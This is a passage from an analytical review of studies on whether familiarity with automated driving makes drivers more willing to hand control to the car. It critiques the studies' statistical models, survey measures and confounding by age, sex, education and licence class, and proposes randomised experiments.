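The published coefficients also show that the result depends on few drivers. If the researchers used the ordinary 0-to-13 scores, the model puts nearly everyone with a score of 2 or less among the internalizers and nearly everyone with 4 or more among the externalizers. For internalizers with a score of 0, driving by day without a task, the model gives women who are unfamiliar with self-driving cars a chance of over 99.9% of handing over control, so familiarity can hardly raise it. For unfamiliar men, the chance is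 below 0.1%, and familiarity raises it to over 99.9%. By a score of 2, unfamiliar men are almost certain to hand over as well. The whole effect therefore depends on unfamiliar men with the lowest scores, and there can't have been many of them.

Ansar and colleagues prefer the latent-class model because it has the best adjusted rho-squared (0.239, compared with 0.102 for the binary model), a measure of fit on which higher is better. But the binary model has the better Akaike information criterion (AIC), on which lower is better. AIC adds 2 points for every quantity that a model estimates, and the latent-class model estimates nine more than the binary one. This raises its AIC by 18 points, while its closer fit lowers it by only about 9.

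The two measures use the same penalty, so they should rank the models in the same order if each model is compared with the same baseline. The latent-class figure of 0.239 is exactly what results from comparing that model with a coin toss for each drive. The binary model would score 0.276 on that baseline. The latent-class model's apparent advantage therefore seems to come from a change of baseline, which would remove the main reason to believe that familiarity affects the choice in one hidden group.

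### Time spent in automation

Ansar and colleagues also analysed the share of each trip that the car drove, and here the evidence for an effect of familiarity is stronger. In a linear regression, familiar drivers spent significantly more of the trip in automation (coefficient 0.40, t = 2.06). The researchers had rescaled the shares, and because the model's constant is negative, the unit is probably one standard deviation rather than the whole trip. They also sorted trips into low, medium and high shares, with boundaries at about 40% and 67%. Judging by those boundaries, 0.40 is probably about ten percentage points, or 30 seconds of a five-minute drive.

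A second model, an ordinal logit, predicted which of the three categories a trip fell into. The coefficient for familiarity was 1.17, which means about three times the odds of being in a higher category. Its t-value of 1.86 is just below the usual threshold for significance, although Ansar and colleagues describe the effect as significant. Three categories need only two boundaries, but the paper reports a third, 17.2 beyond the second. This looks like another value that could not be estimated reliably from the data.

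Both analyses cover only trips in which the driver handed over control once. Judging by the fit statistics, there were about 106 such trips. Ansar and colleagues excluded trips in which drivers refused to hand over or switched back and forth, and they name this as the main limitation of their research. It matters for the dispute about familiarity because a driver with calibrated trust might let the car drive on a clear stretch, take back control in a busy one and then hand over again. If familiar drivers did this more than others, the analyses left out the trips that would show their caution.

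When a driver hands over control once and never takes it back, the share of the trip spent in automation depends entirely on how soon they hand over. Drivers familiar with self-driving cars may have been more willing to let the car drive, or they may have worked out sooner how to hand over control. Either could explain a 30-second difference, and the study does not separate them. This analysis also leaves out earlier hand-over experience.

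The strongest predictor of time in automation was how much drivers accelerated while driving by hand (0.48, t = 6.73). Ansar and colleagues suggest that this could reflect erratic decisions about control, or driving at night and with a secondary task. Another possible explanation is that handing over early could itself raise average acceleration, because a driver who does so has done little by hand except get the car up to speed. If so, the 56% of variation that the model explains is weaker evidence about drivers than it seems.

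### Something else to do

A secondary task had a clearer effect than familiarity on whether drivers handed over control. They did so in 82% of drives with a newspaper or game and 68% of drives without one. The evidence for the task's effect is also better, because the researchers decided which drives included a task but did not control how familiar drivers were with self-driving cars.

Ansar and colleagues conclude that people hand over when they want to do something else or when driving demands more concentration, as at night. Their scenario counts support the first half of that conclusion much better than the second. (These counts class 88 drives as having a task, not 93, so the totals differ slightly from those above.)

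| | With a secondary task | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 33 of 45 drives (73%) | 28 of 41 drives (68%) |
| Night | 40 of 43 drives (93%) | 28 of 43 drives (65%) |

Drivers handed over control more often at night than by day only when they also had something to read or play. Perhaps people who would glance at a phone while driving by day were unwilling to do it in the dark. The binary model also includes a negative coefficient for driving at night in rain and heavy traffic, which Ansar and colleagues take as a sign of discomfort. The coefficient is not quite significant, and drivers still handed over in 17 of the 22 drives under those conditions.

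The pilot gives the same impression. Of the 19 times that participants preferred the automated car, 14 were on trips where they could read or play, although only half of the pilot's scenarios offered that option. Wagner (2023), in *The Influence of Cognitive Load on Operator Decision-Making When Using Vehicle Automation*, likewise concluded that drivers' decisions to use automation depend on when and how their mental load changes.

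Participants may reasonably have taken the newspaper as a hint that the experimenters wanted them to let the car drive. The hint would be weaker in a driver's own car, but the driver would still want to do something other than drive.

### Drivers on a real road

Halama, Thüring and Brandenburg (2023), in *The Effects of Type of Road and Driver Personality*, observed the same kind of choice in traffic. Thirty-eight drivers drove a Tesla Model S around a 24-km course north of Berlin for about an hour. They could use Autopilot, its Level 2 system, whenever the car made it available. The experimenters recorded what drivers did during six stretches of about two minutes each.

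Drivers let the car control both steering and speed at some point in 70% of the stretches, and speed alone in another 21%. They handed over neither in the other 9%. On the motorway, they handed over both in 76% of stretches, compared with 63% on rural roads. The car offered automation only when it detected suitable conditions, which may explain some of the difference.

None of the drivers had used a Level 2 system before, but 35 of the 38 had some experience with driver assistance, such as adaptive cruise control. The experiment therefore can't compare experienced drivers with complete beginners. Over one hour, drivers did not steadily hand over more as they got used to the car. They handed over both steering and speed in 50 of the first 76 stretches, 59 of the next 76 and 49 of the last. In the month-long Volvo study, by contrast, drivers took their hands off the wheel far more often by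 the end. An hour may be too short for such a change, and Halama and colleagues note that two experimenters in the car, asking questions and taking notes, probably kept drivers more cautious than they would have been alone.

Affinity for technology, or how much a person enjoys dealing with technical systems, predicted use. Its correlation with the proportion of stretches in which a driver handed over control was 0.46, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. This is some of the better evidence for the self-selection view, because it connects enthusiasm to what people did in traffic and not just to their survey answers. However, drivers filled in the questionnaire after the drive, and an enjoyable hour in a Tesla might have led some to report a greater fondness for technology. The participants were also unusually keen on technology, averaging 5.05 out of 6, and Halama and colleagues suspect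 that the chance to drive an automated car attracted people who were likely to use it.

Drivers were also more likely to use the automation in stretches where they rated it useful (a correlation of 0.43) or trustworthy (0.25). In a University of Michigan simulator study, *Understanding trust and acceptance of automated vehicles*, participants switched between manual and automated driving, and the researchers related objective measures of acceptance to trust, preferences for control and experience with technology. The results were mixed overall, but trust after the drive was an important part of acceptance. Participants who were comfortable with other people driving them trusted the automation more. As in Toronto, the link between a person's background and behaviour was much less consistent than survey results might suggest.

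Drivers' behaviour also depends on which controls they have. In *Take the Wheel* (2016), Mok, Johns and colleagues had a simulated car weave within its lane for ten seconds at a time. Nine of the ten drivers who could correct the steering without switching off the automation intervened at least once, compared with five of the ten who could intervene only by taking back control completely. The other five left the automation on while it drove badly, though the researchers had told everyone to let the car do most of the driving. Measuring only time in automation would make these five look willing to let the car drive, but some may just have found it too much trouble to take over.

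### What would settle the question

An experiment could distinguish between the views if researchers controlled who became familiar with the automation, then let drivers choose when to use it. They would recruit people who had never used Level 2 or Level 3 automation, ask what they already knew about it, and randomly assign half of them to practise handing over and taking back control. The other half would spend the same time on ordinary simulator driving. Everyone would then make several drives, with and without a secondary task, and the researchers would record every hand-over and every voluntary return to manual driving, including on trips with several of each.

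Ebnali, Lamb and Fathi compared a control group with three groups that received a familiarization tour before a simulated automated drive, by video or in one of two kinds of virtual reality. The tours improved drivers' trust and how well they took back control and returned it to the car. The study tested how well drivers could switch, but a test of their willingness to do so would have to let them refuse.

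It would also need many more drivers than any of these studies had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between 72% and 79% in Toronto, researchers would need about 600 drivers in each group if each drove once, or fewer if each drove several times.

If the drivers with practice handed over more often than the control group, familiarity would have made them more willing to share control. Handing over less often, or taking back control more in easy conditions, would mean it had made them cautious. More hand-overs on clear roads and fewer in heavy rain would point to better calibration, even if the total stayed the same. If practice made no difference, but people who already knew more about self-driving cars before the study handed over more often in both groups, that would be the best evidence yet for self-selection.

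## Whether reading, riding and practising have different effects

An experiment on practice would test only one kind of familiarity. Most people know self-driving cars from articles and videos, and a few have ridden in a driverless shuttle or taxi. A reader may learn about a rare crash, but not what it feels like when the car brakes for a pedestrian. A passenger learns that, but will probably never see the car fail. Drivers who use automation also learn where it will switch on, how closely to watch it and how hard it is to take back control. If these lessons have different effects on willingness to share control, a researcher who surveys readers and one who observes drivers could correctly reach opposite conclusions about familiarity.

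### A three-minute video

Kacperski, Ulloa and colleagues (2023), in *Creating inclusive mobility systems*, randomly assigned 799 German residents either to watch a three-minute video of a simulated ride, seen from inside a fully automated car, or to look at a still picture of the car's display. In the video, the car passed roadworks, merged with other traffic, left the motorway to avoid a jam and parked, all without problems, while a voice gave directions and explained some of the car's decisions. Both groups then rated statements such as "I would be willing to use autonomous cars" from 1 to 7.

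The researchers did not ask these questions beforehand, and relied on random assignment to make the two groups similar.

| Attitude | Effect of the video, in points | 95% interval | Extra effect for people older than average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to use | +0.59 | 0.33 to 0.86 | +0.28 |
| Trust | +0.45 | 0.21 to 0.69 | +0.19 (not significant) |
| Expected ease of use | +0.35 | 0.12 to 0.58 | +0.25 |
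| Expected safety | +0.33 | 0.10 to 0.56 | +0.17 (not significant) |

The constant in Kacperski and colleagues' model for intention to use is 3.50, which makes sense only on the original seven-point scale, although they call their coefficients standardised. The last column seems to be the extra effect for each additional standard deviation of age, or roughly 15 years in this sample. On that reading, the video raised intention to use by about 0.9 points among people in their early sixties and 0.3 points among people of about 30. The researchers had also expected a larger effect on people with less education, but found no significant difference.

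The effect of 0.59 points is modest, at about 0.3 standard deviations, but it covers a tenth of the scale. The ten-minute automated drive in the Florida simulator raised a similar score by about 3% of its range. This difference doesn't mean that watching works better than sitting in the driver's seat, because the German viewers had more room to change. The Florida volunteers were already keen, while the Germans who saw only the picture were slightly negative on average.

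The comparison is also flawed because only people who watched the video were tested on what they saw. They had to answer three questions, and the researchers removed anyone who got one wrong. If people with little interest in automated cars paid less attention, the remaining viewers were probably keener on these cars from the start, and the true effect is smaller than the one in the table.

Kacperski and colleagues also told half the participants, again at random, that they could choose how much information the car gave them. This had no significant effect on average, but it raised intention to use among younger people and those with less education, and lowered it among older people and graduates.

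### Articles first, then a drive

In *Trust in Automation as a Matter of Media Influence and Experience*, Feldhütter, Gold and colleagues measured attitudes after reading and again after driving. Their 28 participants in Munich were aged 21 to 28 and had never used highly automated driving (roughly what is now called Level 3). They read two newspaper articles and watched a video, which together covered the risks and benefits. They then spent 45 minutes in a simulator, where they handed over control by pressing a button.

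Participants answered the same questionnaire three times. The averages below combine the separate figures for the 14 men and 14 women.

| Attitude | At the start | After the articles and video | After the drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort (1–5) | 4.13 | 3.84 | 3.61 |
| Discomfort (1–5) | 2.02 | 2.47 | 2.56 |
| Driving enjoyment (1–5) | 2.62 | 3.07 | 2.50 |
| Intention to use (1–5) | 3.24 | 3.34 | 3.08 |
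| Trust (1–7) | 4.88 | 5.10 | 5.12 |

After the articles and video, participants expected the car to be less comfortable and more stressful. Feldhütter and colleagues think the participants had started with mistaken expectations, which the media corrected, so the drive held few surprises. This fits the view that learning about automation makes people more cautious. But participants also expected to enjoy the car more, perhaps because the video showed a BMW and they associated the brand with sporty driving. That hope disappeared in the simulator, where some of them were bored. (The results section describes the changes in enjoyment the other way round, but the published averages and the discussion agree on a rise followed by a fall.)

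Trust and intention to use did not change significantly at either stage, but the drive was unlikely to improve them. Participants received five takeover requests while travelling at 120 km/h, and each time they had six seconds to avoid a broken-down vehicle. The UN regulation for automated lane keeping allows ten seconds. Of the 15 people interviewed afterwards, eight said they had too little time, and four ruled out using such a car on real roads. A calmer drive might have had a better effect, since people in the European Level 3 road tests were more willing to use the system if they had felt at ease.

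The study cannot show how driving affects people who have read nothing, because all the participants read first, and the researchers had explained the system and its takeover requests even before the first questionnaire. The study also had no group that only answered the questions. With 28 people, it could reliably detect only changes of about half a standard deviation or more, so it might well have missed an effect as large as that of the German video.

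The content of the information probably matters as much as whether people get it by reading, watching or driving. The German video showed a trip without problems, and trust rose. In Hergeth and colleagues' experiment, people who had learned about takeover requests trusted the car less than people who had not. The Munich articles contained both good and bad news, and trust hardly changed. A fair comparison between reading and driving would therefore need to give both groups the same good and bad information about the car.

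### Knowing a bit and knowing a lot

How much people know may also matter, and more knowledge may not always have the same effect. *Exploring the Correlation Between Preexisting Knowledge and Public Perception of Self-Driving Cars* (Othman, 2023) reports a survey of 2,447 people in the United States. They said whether they already knew about self-driving vehicles and, if so, whether they knew "a bit" or "a lot", and rated their interest, trust and concern from 1 to 5.

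In all nine regions of the country, people who knew a little about self-driving cars were the most interested in riding in them and the least concerned about them. They were also the most trusting in seven regions. In five regions, people who knew a lot were less interested in riding than people who knew nothing. Othman suspects that the best-informed people have seen more bad news about the technology.

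A curve like this could explain some of the disagreement about familiarity. A researcher who compared people who knew nothing with people who knew a bit would find that knowledge makes people more willing. Comparing people who knew a bit with people who knew a lot would give the opposite result.

However, the statistics behind the curve are not reliable. In the East South Central region, people who knew nothing and people who knew a lot both had an average interest of exactly 3, yet Othman reports a significant difference between them (p = 0.03). In the Mountain region, the averages for people who knew a bit are 56/17, 57/17 and 58/17. Three averages in seventeenths would be very unlikely in a large group, so these figures may come from very few people. Othman also did not adjust for age or sex.

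Even if the curve is real, it is based on how much people thought they knew. In Greenwood and Baldwin's survey, people who rated themselves as moderately sophisticated with technology scored highest on a test about driver assistance. Some of those who say they know a bit may therefore know more than those who say they know a lot. If so, Othman's results would not show that extensive knowledge makes people cautious.

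### Passengers in shuttles and robotaxis

First-hand experience of driverless cars is still rare. Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, reports that more than nine in ten US adults have never ridden in one. The figures come from a February survey of 5,119 adults by Pew Research Center (2026), in which 71% said they would be "not too" or "not at all" comfortable in a driverless car. In Los Angeles County, 5% of respondents had recently ridden in one, while 28% had recently used services such as Uber and Lyft, according to *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars*.

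National opinion therefore comes almost entirely from people who have never ridden in a driverless car. *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (Broderick, 2026) reported in October that Americans may be warming to self-driving cars, but first rides can explain only a small part of any change. Unease is common in other countries too. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found that Britons were the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) found that in 2024, 57% of people across 29 countries were uncomfortable about riding in one. Differences between countries accounted for only 5 to 7% of the variation in the attitudes studied, so living in a country with more driverless cars probably explained little.

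Comparing riders with other people in such polls would reveal little about the effect of riding, because the polls include so few riders. At 5% of 5,119 people, the national survey has only about 256, and the Los Angeles sample has about 64. The margin of error for riders alone would be at least 6 percentage points in the national survey and 12 in Los Angeles.

Riders also differ from non-riders in age and education. In a survey of 8,567 US adults by the TBD National Center at the University of Texas, 12.8% of people aged 25 to 44 had ridden in an automated vehicle, compared with 1.1% of those aged 65 and over. The figure was 18.1% for people with graduate degrees and 3.1% for those with some college education or an associate degree. A simple comparison of riders with non-riders would therefore largely compare younger, highly educated people with everyone else.

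Field studies usually find that people's attitudes are more favourable after a first ride. Kacperski and colleagues cite a field experiment in Beijing by Dai, Li and Liu (2021) in which attitudes improved most among people with less education. They also cite a study of older adults in which a shuttle ride and a simulator drive raised trust and perceived safety equally. If that result holds more widely, riding in a real vehicle has little advantage over a good simulation.

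Surveys taken only after a ride are less informative. On one night in June 2018, visitors to a science festival in Berlin could ride an automated shuttle around two hospital campuses at up to 12 km/h, with an operator on board. Zoellick, Kuhlmey and colleagues (2019), in *Amused, accepted, and used?*, surveyed 125 passengers as they got off. Their intention to use averaged 3.68 out of 5. But like the shuttle passengers in Las Vegas, these people had chosen to ride, and the researchers had no answers from before the ride or from non-riders for comparison.

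The Berlin results are more useful for separating trust from the wish to ride. Average trust was only 3.29, not far above the middle of the scale. Once the researchers took account of how much people liked the shuttle and how safe they felt, trust no longer predicted whether they intended to use one. The shuttle travelled at 12 km/h, so it is understandable that passengers were highly amused and felt almost no fear. People can enjoy a ride like that and want another without much confidence in the technology. 31% of the passengers had no driving licence, so their answers cannot show how they would share control of a car.

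Even a licensed driver gives up no control of her own when she takes a robotaxi, because a stranger would have driven her in an ordinary taxi. The computer replaces that stranger, whereas in her own car it would replace her. Somebody who thinks she drives better than most people could sensibly accept the robotaxi and keep the automation in her own car switched off.

People may also choose a robotaxi for reasons that don't apply in their own cars. In the Los Angeles survey, 21% of women considered driverless services safe from harassment or crime, compared with 13% for services with a driver. But only 9% of all respondents considered driverless cars safe from crashes, the lowest figure for any form of transport in the survey. A woman travelling alone at night might choose a robotaxi because nobody else is in it, even though she worries about its driving. In her own car, she would have the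 same worry about automated driving but no stranger to avoid.

Riders also learn habits that are unsafe at lower levels of automation. A robotaxi passenger can sleep or read for the whole trip, but doing so is dangerous for a Level 2 driver. These habits may explain why shuttle riders in the Toronto takeover study found requested takeovers more demanding than other drivers did.

### From a car to a vehicle on the pavement

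A robotaxi ride could still make a driver more willing to share control of her own car if trust in one automated vehicle carries over to another. Hunter, Ulwelling and colleagues (2023), in *The future of mobility-as-a-service*, examined this with a car and a small personal vehicle that travels along the pavement among pedestrians. Their 48 participants in California wore virtual-reality headsets and sat on a moving platform. Half used the car in the morning and the pavement vehicle in the afternoon, and the others did the reverse. The researchers told participants to monitor both vehicles, as drivers must at Level 2, but the simulator only recorded when they wanted to take over and did not let them do so.

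In interviews, 13 of the 24 people who had started with the car said their trust had carried over to the pavement vehicle. Four said it had not, and the other seven gave no usable answer. Some of the 13 assumed that the same company had developed both vehicles. One of the four thought the pavement was too unpredictable for experience in the car to be relevant.

The questionnaires provide much less evidence that trust transfers. Hunter and colleagues compared people who used the pavement vehicle after the car with people who used it first. They measured five aspects of trust, including reliability, predictability and the developers' intentions. Only trust in the developers' intentions differed significantly, and only among people who had chosen a cautious driving style. Before their first drive in the pavement vehicle, those who had already used the car scored 6.58 on this measure, and those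 who had not scored 5.71.

Even that difference may be due to chance. The researchers compared five aspects of trust at four points in time, separately for people who preferred cautious and aggressive driving, which makes 40 comparisons. Two were significant at the 5% level, which is about the number expected by chance. Each comparison involved only 6 people who had used the car first and 12 who had not, so the study could easily have missed a real transfer of trust.

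Hunter and colleagues do not report the reverse comparison, from the pavement vehicle to the car, so it is unclear whether order matters. Starting with the car might help because cars are familiar, or a calm first trip in any automated vehicle might work just as well. The two simulated vehicles also used the same kind of voice alerts and highlighted hazards in the same way. A robotaxi and a private car with lane centring have less in common, so trust may carry over less easily between them. The AAA Foundation's national surveys also suggest this, since trust in Level 2 rose while trust in driverless cars fell.

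Before each session of the experiment, the researchers told participants that the vehicle was completely reliable. Even after being told this, people in the morning session who preferred a cautious driving style gave higher ratings on all five aspects of trust once they had taken a tutorial drive of a few minutes through empty streets. Their trust then changed little during the longer drives. A short demonstration may therefore increase trust more than a description alone, although some of the rise could come from answering the same questions again.

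### Giving everyone the same trip

To separate the effects of these kinds of familiarity, researchers could give people the same trip in different forms. They would recruit licensed drivers who had never used Level 2 or Level 3 automation, put them in groups of five and assign roles at random within each group. One person would drive a simulated Level 3 car, handing over and taking back control. Another would sit in the passenger seat and experience the same traffic, braking and takeover requests. Of the other three, one would watch a recording of the trip, one would read an account of it, and one would spend the time on something unrelated.

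Everyone in a group who learned about the car would therefore learn about the same events, so a difference between readers and drivers could not be due to readers hearing about a crash while drivers had a smooth ride. Some trips should go well and others should include a problem, such as a late takeover request, to test whether reading about a problem has the same effect as experiencing it.

A few days later, each person would drive the simulated car alone and decide when to hand over control, on clear roads and in difficult conditions. The researchers would record every hand-over and every voluntary return to manual driving, then repeat the test a month later. They would need about 175 people for each form of the trip to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations in time spent in automation, which is about the size of the German video's effect on intention to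 use. To detect a difference half as large, they would need about 700 for each form.

Comparing drivers with their passengers would be the most informative, because both would have felt the same movements and seen the same road, but only the driver would have had the controls. If passengers later handed over control as readily as drivers did, robotaxi rides could plausibly change how people use their own cars. If only the drivers differed from people who had done something unrelated, surveys of readers and passengers would be a poor guide to willingness to share control. If reading about a trip made people more cautious but driving it made them more willing, much of the disagreement about familiarity would come from researchers studying different kinds of familiarity.

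## Separating familiarity from age, sex, education and licence

Until researchers run experiments like these, most evidence will come from comparing drivers who are familiar with self-driving cars to drivers who are not, and these groups usually differ in other ways too. Suppose a survey reaches 100 younger drivers, 80 of whom are familiar with self-driving cars, and 100 older drivers, 20 of whom are. Suppose also that 80% of the younger drivers and 40% of the older ones would hand over control, and that familiarity makes no difference within either age group.

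| Would hand over control | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Younger drivers | 64 of 80 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Older drivers | 8 of 20 (40%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| Everyone | 72 of 100 (72%) | 48 of 100 (48%) |

In the example, familiarity doesn't change any driver's willingness to share control. Familiar drivers still appear 24 percentage points more willing because most of them are young. The gap disappears when the researcher compares drivers of the same age.

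Comparing people within groups like this is called stratification. It works well for one or two traits, but with more traits, each group soon has too few people. The Toronto simulator study recorded two sexes, four age bands, four levels of education and four kinds of licence, which makes 128 possible combinations for 68 participants.

Regression avoids this problem by assuming that the effects of different traits add up. In the example, a regression that includes age would estimate willingness as 40%, plus 40 points for being young and nothing for being familiar. A regression on the same data without age would estimate it as 48%, plus 24 points for being familiar. But the assumption can be wrong. If familiarity affected only older drivers, a simple regression would give an average effect that was true of neither age group. Regression also cannot adjust for unmeasured confounders, as *The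 role of causal reasoning and directed acyclic graphs in multivariable regression* points out.

### Confounders and mediators

Age is a confounder in this example because it affects both familiarity and willingness. A mediator can produce the same numbers. Suppose 80 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women are familiar with self-driving cars, and 80% of familiar people and 40% of unfamiliar people would hand over control, whatever their sex. Then 72% of the men and 48% of the women are willing, and the gap disappears when the researcher compares men and women who are equally familiar.

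Being male makes people more likely to be familiar with self-driving cars, and familiarity makes them more willing to share control. Adjusting for familiarity blocks this effect of sex, so the gap between men and women disappears even though sex does affect willingness.

The numbers are the same in both examples, so no statistical test on them can distinguish a confounder from a mediator. Researchers have to decide from what they know about causes. Ho (2025), in *Regression adjustment for causal inference*, advises them to adjust for confounders, but generally not for mediators or colliders. A collider is something that both factors of interest affect. Signing up for a driverless-car trial is probably a collider, because both knowledge of the technology and keenness to try it may lead people to sign up. Among those who sign up, the people who know little must mostly be keen, which can hide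 a real link between knowledge and willingness or create a false one.

Which traits to adjust for also depends on the effect being studied. *Take-Over Intention during Conditionally Automated Driving in China* reports that more educated drivers were more willing to give up control when it was safe, possibly because they understood the technology better. If that explanation is right, researchers should adjust for education when estimating the effect of understanding, but should not adjust for understanding when estimating the full effect of education.

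### Having heard of self-driving cars

Charness, Yoon and colleagues (2018), in *Predictors of Attitudes Toward Autonomous Vehicles*, examined sex, age, knowledge and personality together. They recruited 414 Americans aged 18 to 73, with a median age of 34, through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. (The paper's abstract gives 441, but the statistical tests fit 414.)

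Each participant first received one of three introductions to self-driving cars, chosen at random and lasting about a minute and a half. One was a written description, and the other two were silent videos of a car driving itself on a motorway, one with somebody in the driver's seat and one with somebody in the back seat. Participants then said whether they had heard of self-driving cars before the study, answered 15 questions about their attitudes and completed a short personality test. The researchers combined the attitude answers into three scores, for concern, eagerness to adopt the technology and willingness to give up driving control.

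The researchers first compared willingness by sex, age group and introduction. Men scored 0.16 on average and women −0.10, on a scale with a standard deviation of 1. The difference was statistically significant (F = 6.40, p = 0.01), but sex accounted for only about 2% of the variation in willingness. Willingness did not differ significantly between people aged 18 to 34 and older people, or between the three introductions.

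The researchers then fitted a regression that added prior knowledge and personality. The coefficients below are standardised, so a coefficient of 0.20 means willingness rises by 0.20 standard deviations for each one-standard-deviation increase in the predictor.

| Predictor of willingness to relinquish control | Coefficient | p |
|---|---|---|
| Being male | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Age | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| Had heard of self-driving cars | 0.20 | below 0.01 |
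| Openness to experience | 0.17 | below 0.01 |
| Extraversion | −0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Type of introduction | 0.01 | 0.86 |

The coefficient for sex roughly halved after the adjustment, from the value of about 0.13 implied by the difference between the men's and women's averages. The 95% interval around the new estimate runs from about −0.04 to 0.18, which still includes the old one. The change is therefore not clear evidence of mediation, in which men would be more willing because more of them had heard of self-driving cars.

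Charness and colleagues also added personality and knowledge at the same time, so either could have caused the fall. For knowledge to explain all of it, the correlation between being male and having heard of self-driving cars would have to be about 0.3. Charness and colleagues do not report that correlation or how many people had heard of the cars.

The result for knowledge is firmer. Its coefficient implies a gap in willingness of at least 0.4 standard deviations between people who had heard of self-driving cars and people who had not. The whole model explained 10% of the variation in willingness, and knowledge explained about 3.5% beyond the other predictors.

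There are reasons to doubt that knowledge caused this gap. The model did not include education, which could affect both knowledge and willingness. Everyone had also read about a self-driving car or watched one just before answering the attitude questions, so all of them had heard of the technology by then. If hearing about it were enough to make people more willing, this introduction should have narrowed the gap. Perhaps those who had heard of it before had learned much more than 90 seconds could teach. Or they may have followed technology news and already been willing, as the self-selection view would predict.

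The willingness score is also an odd measure, because none of the five questions that count most towards it is about handing over control. Four are about whether computers can drive, or make decisions, as well as people, and the fifth is about how likely the person would be to ride in a car with a human taxi driver. The questions about riding in a self-driving car, feeling comfortable in one and buying one mostly went into the eagerness score instead, which prior knowledge did not predict (0.02, p = 0.72). In this survey, having heard of self-driving cars was therefore associated with believing that computers can drive well and with less concern about the cars, but not with wanting to use one.

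The introductions were the only part of people's knowledge that the researchers controlled. Everybody received one, so finding no difference between the introductions doesn't show that introductions have no effect. In the German experiment, some people saw only a still picture instead of the three-minute video, and the video raised intention to use.

Charness and colleagues conclude that even limited exposure helps to allay people's concerns, and they recommend information campaigns. Such campaigns might work, but the survey cannot show that they would. Charness and colleagues acknowledge that their yes-or-no question did not measure how much people knew or record where they learned it, and that people who work online may be unusually open to technology.

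### What an Ontario licence measures

A driving licence is harder to interpret than age or sex, because it reflects several traits at once. The Toronto study recorded whether each driver had a G1, G2 or G licence, the three stages of an ordinary Ontario car licence, or a licence from elsewhere. The Government of Ontario's *Get a G driver’s licence* sets out the stages:

- A G1 licence is for learners aged 16 or over who have passed a vision test and a knowledge test. They must drive with a fully licensed person who has at least four years' experience. They may not drive between midnight and 5 a.m., or use major motorways unless they are with an instructor.
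- A G2 licence requires a road test, usually after 12 months with a G1, or eight months for those who take an approved course. Its holders may drive alone on any road.
- A full G licence requires a second road test, after at least 12 more months.

The youngest possible holder of a G licence is 17 years and eight months old. Licence class is only loosely related to age. Someone who learns to drive at 40 starts with a G1, and a 19-year-old may have a G.

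Licence class is also an imperfect measure of practice, especially for people who learned to drive abroad. According to the Government of Ontario's *Exchange an out-of-province driver's licence*, drivers from elsewhere in Canada, most of the United States and certain other countries can exchange their licences. Under the 2026 rules, drivers from other places can get credit for no more than a year of experience. They must pass the G2 road test and wait at least 12 months before attempting the final road test. Somebody who has driven for 20 years in a country whose licences can't be exchanged could therefore hold the same licence as a local teenager.

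A licence from outside Ontario often marks a newcomer, since new residents may use one for only 60 days. But the holder could also be a visitor, or a resident who never exchanged the licence because they don't drive in Ontario. Most of the Toronto participants were students, and some may well have come from overseas and travelled by bus. The category also includes drivers from Quebec, who may have driven on Canadian roads for decades.

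### Licence, age and sex in the Toronto simulator

The table shows how often each group handed over control in the 172 simulated drives. The last column gives refusals, calculated from the percentages that Ansar and colleagues report.

| Group | Drives | Handed over control | Drives with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 licence | 15 | 86.7% | 2 |
| G2 licence | 26 | 73.1% | 7 |
| G licence | 87 | 69.0% | 27 |
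| Licence from outside Ontario | 44 | 86.4% | 6 |
| Aged 18–24 | 36 | 75.0% | 9 |
| Aged 25–29 | 64 | 82.8% | 11 |
| Aged 30–39 | 57 | 68.4% | 18 |
| Aged 40–65 | 15 | 73.3% | 4 |
| Men | 117 | 75.2% | 29 |
| Women | 55 | 76.4% | 13 |

Among people with Ontario licences, those at an earlier stage handed over more often. This could mean that learners are glad to let the car drive while experienced drivers trust themselves more, but the G1 figure comes from only 15 drives, or about six people. If two of those drives had gone the other way, the rate would have been 73%, the same as for G2. Handovers also didn't fall steadily with years of driving experience. Drivers with less than two years' experience handed over in 77.4% of drives, compared with 73.1% for two to five years, 79.6% for five to ten years and 72.7% for more than ten years.

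Education shows no steady trend. Drivers with college diplomas handed over control in 71.9% of drives, those with bachelor's degrees in 78.6%, those with master's degrees in 80.0% and those with doctorates in 71.9%. Men and women handed over control at almost the same rate, although men had scored higher on willingness in the Florida State survey.

The statistical models include both these traits and the driving conditions. The first three rows below come from models of whether drivers handed over control at all, and the other rows come from the linear regression of how much of the trip the car drove.

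| Characteristic | What the model predicts | Coefficient | t-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence from outside Ontario | Handing over, among "externalizers" | 1.40 | 2.30 |
| Man with a G licence | Handing over, binary model | −0.85 | −2.08 |
| Aged 30–39 | Handing over, binary model | −0.87 | −1.90 |
| Licence from outside Ontario | Share of trip automated | −0.59 | −3.60 |
| Aged over 40 | Share of trip automated | 0.89 | 3.44 |
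| Woman | Share of trip automated | 0.25 | 1.67 |

For a driver who would otherwise have a 79% chance of handing over control, being a man with a G licence lowers the chance to 62%. However, the model includes this combination without separate terms for being male and having a G licence. The coefficient therefore compares men who have G licences with all women and the other men, so it cannot show whether sex, licence or the combination matters. In the mixed logit model, which let the effect vary between people, the estimate was −0.77 and no longer significant. Its figures also imply that the effect was positive for about a third of men with G licences.

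The results for age do not form a simple pattern. People in their thirties were less likely to hand over control, significantly so in the mixed model (−1.17) and among externalizers (−1.06), though not quite in the binary model. People over 40 let the car drive for more of the trip, by perhaps 22 percentage points. But they handed over in only 11 drives, out of roughly 106 trips in that analysis, so two or three enthusiastic people could account for the result.

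### Are newcomers more careful?

Drivers with outside licences were more likely than other drivers to hand over control, at least among externalizers, the hidden group who tend to believe that outside forces control events. For an externalizer with none of the model's other characteristics, an outside licence raises the chance of handing over from 69% to 90%. But when drivers with outside licences did hand over, the car drove for about 15 percentage points less of the trip than it did for other drivers, or 45 seconds less of a five-minute drive.

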